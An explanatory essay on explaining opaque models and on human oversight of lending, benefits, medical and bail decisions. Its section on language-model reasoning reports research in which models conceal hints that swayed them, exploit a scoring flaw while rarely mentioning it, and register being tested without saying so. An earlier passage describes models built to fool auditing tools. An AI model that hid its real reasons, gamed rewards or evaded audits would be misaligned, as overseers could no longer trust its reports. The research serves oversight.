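An opaque model has no points table, so a lender needs another way to find out what lowered a score. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula roughly describes how the model behaves for applications similar to the original.

SHAP, from 2017, uses an idea that the economist Lloyd Shapley developed to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default, compared with 10% for someone with average income and debts. The lender also runs the model with her income and average debts, which gives 16%, and with average income and her debts, which gives 12%.

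If the lender first replaces the average income with hers, the risk rises by 6 points, and replacing the average debts with hers then adds 14. In the opposite order, debts add 2 points and income adds 18. SHAP averages the two orders, attributing 12 points to income and 8 to debts, which add up to the 20 points that separate her from the average. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to run, so the software usually relies on a sample or a shortcut.

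One way to test such an explanation is to reset the factors it names and see how much the score changes. Here, giving the applicant an average income would cut her risk from 30% to 12%, while giving her average debts would cut it only to 16%, so income does matter more. If resetting the top factor barely changed the score, the list would be unfaithful.

In the example, most of the extra risk comes from combining a low income with heavy debts, but the figures of 12 and 8 leave this out. Shapley values also depend on the comparison group. For the points table, they would again be 20 and 10 or 10 and 25, depending on whose averages the lender used.

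Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. SHAP got a 5 for naming only factors that affect the output, and LIME got a 2. LIME also got a 1 for stability, because it relies on random alterations and can give different explanations for the same case. The researchers based these ratings on their judgment of the literature, not on measurements, and revised them from a first draft by ChatGPT. They also note that the shortcuts used to calculate SHAP can make it less faithful.

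Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had encountered such conflicts at work and had no principled way to resolve them.

A dishonest lender could rig these explanations. LIME and SHAP both run artificial cases through the model, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed that a model can be built to recognize those cases and treat them differently from real ones. One such model judged real loan applicants by their sex but artificial ones by the size of their repayments relative to their income. The explanations could then point to repayments and miss the discrimination. Few lenders are likely to go to this trouble, but a regulator that accepts SHAP figures as proof that a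 lender does not discriminate is relying on a test the lender can rig. The regulator should rerun the model on real applications.

### "You would have been approved if"

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) illustrates counterfactual explanations with a driver who was fined for running a red light and would not have been fined if they had stopped. It compares such explanations to how lawyers argue from precedent, by finding the closest case with a different outcome and identifying the fact that distinguishes it.

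The applicant with 60 points needed 30 more. She would have passed with an income of $70,000, or with ten years of credit history. Counterfactuals like these are easier to check than SHAP figures, because the lender can run the altered application and see whether the model approves it.

But it may be a poor way to meet the legal requirement. Neither statement identifies the main reason for the refusal, and the lender decides which one to send. Some counterfactuals also describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with ten years of credit history. Software that searches for small changes can find a different one each time it runs, and Sovrano and colleagues rated one popular program, DiCE, lowest for stability.

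*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how this instability could conceal unfairness. The researchers trained models under which two groups of applicants seemed to need similar improvements. But when applications from the favored group were altered slightly, that group received suggestions that were up to 20 times easier to carry out. Following any of the suggestions would have changed the model's decision, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

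### What heat maps show

Medical imaging software often explains its output with a heat map. One common method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colors the most influential areas. Another covers parts of the image in turn and records how much the output changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the heat maps again. A faithful map should change completely. Some methods passed this test, but others produced nearly the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph, which are the same whatever the network has learned.

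Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test and others to eight methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Every method failed at least one test. Five failed the test with random parameters on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on X-rays of pneumonia. The researchers also compared the heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked, using a measure on which a perfect match scores 1. For collapsed lungs, the best heat map scored 0.22, while a network trained specifically to outline the abnormality scored 0.40.

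A map can differ from the radiologists' marks and still be faithful, though. If a network recognizes collapsed lungs by the tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map should highlight the tubes. A map that highlighted the lung instead would look better to a radiologist but would hide the network's reliance on the tubes.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image the model used, not how it used them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrates this with two heat maps of a photograph of a husky. One shows which pixels support the answer "husky" and the other shows which support "transverse flute", yet the two look much the same.

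### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) is the best-known argument against post hoc explanation. She argues that a simple explanation that matches an opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and that people will not know which cases those are.

Rudin thinks an unfaithful explanation may have misled ProPublica, the news organization that investigated the COMPAS risk scores in 2016. Its journalists fitted a simple formula to the scores and concluded that race affected the scores even after accounting for age and criminal record. The formula assumed that risk changes steadily with age. If COMPAS treats age in a more complicated way, Rudin argues, race could have appeared to matter in the formula without mattering in COMPAS. That would not show that COMPAS was fair, since criminal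 records reflect unequal policing. But it does show that a post hoc explanation can lead people to accuse a model wrongly, as well as to trust it wrongly.

Rudin also argues that institutions seldom need opaque models for this kind of work. She thinks that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her team found a set of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three priors. They predict no rearrest for everyone else.

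Rudin has similar evidence from lending. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition and asked teams to build an opaque model from home equity loan records and then explain it. Her team at Duke University instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

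### Why Babic and colleagues would keep opaque models in medicine

Babic and colleagues share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion for health care. They say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding", the feeling that they understand a model better when they do not. Changing a few pixels can completely change the explanation of a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis. When a system makes a mistake, investigators who trust its explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. The problem gets worse if the system has several opaque parts, because investigators have to combine a partial explanation of each.

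They also think the explanations can do harm. Doctors may take a plausible explanation as support for what they already believe and become too confident. If regulators approved only models that a simple method could approximate well, developers would have to avoid the most complex ones, which may be the most accurate for images and genetic data.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. This gives a doctor the same kind of information as a counterfactual explanation, but she chooses which changes to try, so the manufacturer cannot pick a flattering example.

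They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If an AI system used predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Patients who lose out have a claim to know the rule in advance.

The disagreement with Rudin is therefore smaller than it seems. Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may not do much better on well-organized records with meaningful entries, such as a few facts from a patient's file. Loan applications are data of this kind. A lender that uses an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy it gains over the best interpretable one. If the gain is negligible, the lender has taken on the problem of finding faithful reasons for its decisions and gained almost nothing. If the gain is substantial,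 some people will get loans that the interpretable model would have refused them, and Rudin's proposal does not settle what the lender should do.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary English. Many current models also produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. The model generates text a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for what comes next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer may also depend on something in the question that does not appear in the reasoning.

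Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A, then asked a new question. The models often chose A even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias, while the rest gave reasons why the wrong answer was correct.

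Models trained to reason at length do better, though not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that when a hint in the question swayed DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, it acknowledged the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this study used only one type of hint, which suggested what someone else thought the answer was.

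*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39%, and many individual results were below 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

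Other researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they carry through to the answer. If they don't, the answer did not depend on that reasoning. The paper finds that the role of the reasoning varies with task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites consistent research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. It also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

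This is discouraging for lenders and benefits agencies because many of their cases are easy for a current model. The model might reach an answer as soon as it has read the file, then write reasons that did not affect that answer.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that a lender could use. The lender would change the facts that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a language model refuses 1,000 applicants and gives low income as the reason each time. The lender reruns every application with a higher income. If the model now approves 900 of them, the stated reason was usually a real one. If it approves only 100, the stated reason is in doubt for the other 900, although some of them may have had a second defect serious enough to cause a refusal by itself. To find out, the lender would have to fix both defects in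 those applications and rerun them. *Position* adds that developers could use such tests to train models to give more faithful reasons.

The hint experiments used older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models get better at reaching answers without writing out their reasoning, the reasons they do write become weaker evidence of how they reached those answers.

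### Can researchers read the model directly?

A faithful explanation could also come from examining the network's internals. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In a statement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey acknowledged that a complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from the same goal, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

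Methods that provide partial explanations are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which that model registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

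The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, however, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings by other methods. Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. A lender that sent applicants these descriptions as its reasons would rely on them more heavily than their developers do.

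Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons, the small units that make up a network. People could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, they could understand 99% to 100% of them. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in the largest models.

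Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, opacity may be less permanent than regulators and courts have assumed. But an output depends on how a great many neurons interact, so understanding them one at a time is not enough to explain it. A lender cannot use this work to meet its legal duty until someone can trace a particular loan refusal through the network and test the result.

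### Reasons without a reasoner

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thinks that even good machine-written reasons can leave something out. His *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool takes the hearing transcript and the evidence and produces a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim, along with an analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the recommendation. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

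Pasquale argues that reviewing such a draft is not the same as deciding the case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge to land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required a government minister to consider the public's submissions, but he read only a summary. The judges held that he had to know what they contained and form his own view of them. A referee who reads a machine's account of a hearing is in much the same position as the minister. Pasquale accepts some limits to this duty. Issuing a fishing license doesn't require a considered judgment, and a minister need not read every one of 700 pages.

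He also objects that a language model merely predicts the next word and has no experience of what a refusal does to someone's life. This objection is weaker than the one about the duty to consider. A claimant who receives a correct decision with accurate reasons may not care whether their author could sympathize with her, and a tired referee may not sympathize either. The duty to consider concerns what the responsible person did, so that objection is harder to answer. If a referee spent five minutes approving a persuasive draft, the reasons in it are not hers, however good they are. Experts have warned that Nevada's courts cannot replace a referee's judgment with their own, so they may be unable to correct a mistake that she signed without noticing.

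### When should an unfaithful justification count?

Suppose a model refuses a disability claim because of a smudged form, and a language model then writes a letter citing a genuine medical report which found that the claimant can do her old job. The letter is unfaithful because it doesn't give the actual cause of the refusal, but it does justify the refusal.

In lending, such a letter should not count. No law entitles an applicant to a loan at a particular income, so a lender can nearly always find an acceptable reason in the file for a refusal. If it could cite any such reason, the duty to give reasons would not help anyone detect discrimination, and the applicant might spend a year fixing something that had not affected the decision. Regulation B therefore requires the lender to cite the factors it actually scored.

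The argument for accepting an unfaithful justification is much stronger when the rules and the facts leave only one lawful outcome. If the claimant can do her old job, a faithful account of the smudged form would not entitle her to benefits. But the letter has to be complete, and a language model told to defend the refusal might leave out a newer report that she has gotten worse, just as the chemotherapy adviser cited only favorable trials.

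An authority can check for selective justifications by comparing a case with similar ones. If a licensing office cites a ten-year-old conviction when it refuses someone, it should find out how many people with similar convictions it has approved. If it approved most of them, the conviction does not explain the refusal and is also a doubtful justification for it. The comparison uses only the office's own records, so it works even if the model is completely opaque.

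Some decisions need faithful reasons even when they are well justified. A benefits agency may have solid proof that it overpaid a claimant, but she still has a legitimate complaint if its model selected her for investigation because of her ethnic origin. The timing of the justification also matters, since under *Chenery* an American agency cannot defend a decision in court with reasons it did not give when it decided.

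An agency can avoid most of these difficulties by having an official decide the claim from the evidence before she sees the model's output. The reasons she writes are then her own, and a court can review them in the usual way. But this takes about as long as deciding the claim without a model, and Nevada wanted its tool to save time.

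## Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Most legal systems let an official consult an opaque model, even before she has formed her own view, as long as a person makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, although under *SCHUFA* a score can count as the decision if someone draws strongly on it. Wisconsin judges may read a secret risk score as long as they have other reasons for the sentence. In the United States, software that advises doctors can escape regulation as a medical device only if the doctor can review the basis of its advice. These rules depend on the person noticing when an output is wrong.

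### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed versions of this rule. From December 2, 2027, companies that supply systems for the high-risk uses on the Act's list must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier builds some of the safeguards into the system and identifies others for the organization that uses it. The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority that protects users of public services, summarizes the article in the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). Overseers must be able to:

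- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

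An overseer can do nearly all of this with an opaque model. She can learn its error rate and press the stop button without knowing how it works. Interpreting its output is harder. She may correctly read a score as meaning that 80% of the claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent, and still not know what in the claim she is reviewing produced it. Her power to override the output is useful only if she can tell when to use it.

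Article 14 will not apply to some systems on the list. A supplier can take a system out of the high-risk category if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. The Defender of Rights worries that public bodies will use this exception for systems that affect individual decisions.

### Review that exists only on paper

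The Defender of Rights argues that a decision is only partly automated if the official does more than make a "token gesture", such as always clicking "confirm". The official must take some meaningful step, such as doing the same task as the algorithm and choosing between the two results if they differ.

Two French admissions systems show how easily review can fall short of this. Many universities use an algorithm to rank applicants from Parcoursup, the national admissions website. An admissions board is supposed to assess each application, usually within about a month. In 2018 the law degree at one Paris university, Panthéon-Sorbonne, attracted 14,777 applications. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 1,200 hours, or about a month's full-time work for eight people.

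Affelnet assigns pupils to high schools using points for their grades and other factors. In 2021 it rejected every choice one girl had made. Her parents, who knew she had good grades, asked for the information behind the decision and found that her school assessments had a value of 0.000. Spotting this error did not require understanding a neural network. A committee was supposed to help the regional director of education assign places, but the Defender of Rights found no sign that it had looked at her case. The Defender of Rights suspects that the authorities decide many other cases automatically, though it had received only one complaint of this kind.

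A nominal reviewer can also help an authority avoid the law. Because France's ban on using sensitive data covers only fully automated decisions, an authority has an incentive to describe its decisions as partly automated. The Defender of Rights recommends binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. Failing that, it suggests a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner, which treats a decision as fully automated if the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself. This test is easier to apply because nobody has to prove what the official did. But it would also treat a decision as fully automated when an official had carefully checked a complete output.

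The French Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court, regards a very high approval rate as one of the main signs of automation bias. A high rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, because if a model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its outputs.

### What a reviewer can add without an explanation

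Suppose a model makes the right recommendation on 950 of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer sees only the recommendations. She cannot tell which 50 are wrong. If she overrides 100 at random, she should expect to correct five mistakes and reverse 95 correct recommendations, leaving 860 correct decisions.

A reviewer with the claimant's file or the patient's scan is in a better position, because she can form her own view and compare it with the output. But if the two disagree, she can't tell from that alone which is wrong. Sybil can predict some cancers before anyone can see them, so a radiologist who sees no cancer on a scan may be wrong to dismiss a high score. In yes-or-no decisions, overriding the model improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right.

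People are not very good at telling right AI suggestions from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 29% of the time.

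### Doctors who received wrong advice

Bad advice can mislead people even when they have other evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

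| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations did little to reduce the harm from the biased model, and the small improvement could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the model responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy still did not recover. The explanations marked the bone with a colored patch, which does not make it clear to a busy clinician that she should ignore the prediction.

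Explanations may add little even when the AI helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the patients. Those physicians scored 73%, compared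 with 85% for the others. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the advice.

The trial suggests that making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, does not prevent it. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse bad advice is than none. Part of the gap may come from the good advice the other physicians had on three more patients.

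A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of them saw the model's general accuracy and, for each patient, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The light showed them where to be careful, without explaining the advice. It may help less in practice, because half of the advice in this trial was wrong. When errors are rare, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms, as with the fraud detector.

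Good advice can outweigh the harm from occasional mistakes. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

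The second opinion was less independent than it looked, because the AI could see the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. An institution that wants two independent opinions has to collect both before showing either one to the other party.

Reviewers can also miss discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. This is unsurprising because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, and the discrimination shows up only when someone compares many of them.

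### Advice that people can check against the file

Reviewers do better when the advice comes with evidence they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Los Angeles Superior Court, where debt collectors often win because the debtor never responds. Court attorneys check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes. The researchers examined 188 cases the collectors had won and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and that the court should have awarded less in 10%.

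The researchers used a language model to build an assistant that states whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

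Nobody can fully explain how the language model reached its conclusions, but the students did not need to know this to check them. If the assistant states that the last payment was in December 2022 and quotes a document, a student can open the document and check. This protects her less if the assistant overlooks a page that contradicts the quotation. Students with the assistant also did only slightly better than the assistant alone. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, students working alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%.

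Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion may help. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this increased accuracy from 71% to 79% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without, so the evidence did no measurable harm. No other form of help in the experiment both improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

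### Judges who override an algorithm

Judges seem less inclined to defer than the doctors in these trials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds that the scores have had modest effects, that judges often override them, and that there is no evidence so far of over-reliance. But most of the tools in these studies are simple formulas, and judges might treat a more accurate, opaque model differently.

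Overriding a formula's bail recommendations helped a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the judge saw the recommendations in a random selection of cases. The formula uses nine factors, mostly about criminal history. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them and 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the formula in every case would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have caused trouble.

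*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. Cases there were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare each judge with the algorithm as if both had released the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

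The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent crime by somebody else. The two groups had similar years of experience, so seniority would not have been a good way to tell them apart.

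### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose a model decides 95% of claims correctly, an official working alone decides 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 of every 100 claims, and the model will be right in 19 of those. If the official always follows her own judgment, accuracy falls to 80%. If she always defers to the model, accuracy stays at 95%, but her review changes no decisions. Better models make this dilemma worse, because they leave fewer mistakes for her to find.

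One solution is to let the official override the model only when she has information it didn't receive. Suppose that in four of the 23 disagreements she has a medical report that wasn't given to the model, and that she is right in three of those four. If she overrides the model only in those cases, accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. She can check a list of the model's inputs to see whether it received the report, without needing an explanation of the output. But she may still go wrong if the model inferred the illness described in the report from something else in the file, because she could then count the illness twice.

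An official who accepts every output can also check its inputs. A scanned form may have a smudge, or a pupil with good grades may have a value of 0.000. She doesn't need to be a better judge than the model to spot these errors. She can also check whether the case is unusual compared with the model's training data. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whom the Defender of Rights cites, considers this part of effective review.

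The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that no single rule suits every reviewer. Most of the judges there would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, but a few would have made worse ones. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges with a good record of overrides, but that record would be hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done after release. Many people would also object to giving judges different powers based on a statistical estimate.

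An institution may also have reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. A claimant may want someone to listen to her, and the public may want an official who has to answer for the decision. A reviewer can meet both needs even if less accurate than the model. But an institution that keeps reviewers for these reasons should not present them as protection against the model's errors.

### What people risk by following or overriding the output

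In malpractice law, a doctor is generally liable if she harms a patient by providing worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and an opaque system recommends 30 mg. If she follows the system and the patient is harmed, she will have trouble defending the dose because she cannot explain why it was right for this patient. If she gives 10 mg and the patient turns out to have needed 30 mg, she can point to normal practice. If the system had recommended the usual 10 mg and she had chosen a different dose, its advice would be evidence against her.

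Her safest course is therefore to follow the system when it agrees with normal practice and ignore it otherwise. But the system can improve on normal practice only by departing from it. Strong trial results would make an unusual recommendation easier to defend, and if most doctors came to rely on the system, ignoring it could become negligent.

Doctors' beliefs about the law may matter as much as the law itself. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, point out that a doctor who fears liability for disregarding an AI may hesitate to use her own judgment, while one who expects to be blamed whatever she does may ignore the AI completely. They interviewed ten physicians, too few to establish which reaction is more common. Some worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and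 Riedl also cite research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risks.

Blame also affects judges, who seldom face lawsuits over their decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer because they could share the blame if a defendant committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably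 improving their decisions.

Officials face a similar imbalance. Maxwell observes that an official may have to explain to her manager why she rejected a recommendation, but needs no justification for accepting one. If a recommendation she accepted turns out to be wrong, she may still take the blame for a system she barely controls. An authority could ask for written reasons in both cases, but writing them would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

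## Which safeguards can take the place of an explanation?

Checking every output by hand is slow, and reviewers often miss errors. Institutions also use other safeguards, such as supervision that they relax as they gather evidence that the model is reliable, or an appeal to someone who decides without the model. Most of these safeguards prevent or correct errors, but few give the person affected the reasons an explanation would have given.

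### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office uses such pilots to learn whether the rule should change.

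Supervision loosens in three stages, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move to the second stage when physicians agree with at least 95% of the system's choices and the system has not missed a "hard stop", a rule that excludes, for example, patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. In the second stage, physicians review cases after the system has issued the prescriptions. In the third, they audit at least 10% of cases each month, plus any case with a reported side effect or a clinical disagreement.

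The company says the first stage has 100 patients and the second up to 500, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different review intervals, including a weekly sample in the last stage. Whichever account is correct, the numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones.

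| True rate of a mistake | Chance that 100 cases include none | Chance that 500 cases include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Under 1% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a mistake are compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. The target of 95% agreement with physicians is even looser. If physicians would disagree with the system in 8% of all cases, it would still have about an 18% chance of meeting the target on its first 100 patients.

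In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, also mentions more than 10,000 earlier test cases, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. But an agreement rate gives a disagreement over the strength of a cream the same weight as a skin cancer that the system mistook for acne. It also doesn't reveal mistakes that the clinicians share with the system.

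The hard stops protect better against rare disasters, and so does the short list of creams and gels from which the system must choose. A rule that blocks the prescription when a patient reports being pregnant on a questionnaire is ordinary code, and engineers can test it on thousands of invented patients. A rule against treating severe acne is harder to test if the system judges severity from photographs.

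In the final stage, the state could easily protect patients better by requiring a minimum number of audited cases instead of a percentage. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month, so a 10% audit covers 20. If a new phone camera made the system wrong in one case out of ten, the audit would have a 12% chance of finding no errors. With 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% audit would cover 200 and almost certainly reveal the problem.

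### Who counts as agreeing with the system?

In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI depended on how agreement was measured. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review a case agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two agreed with the AI 97% of the time.

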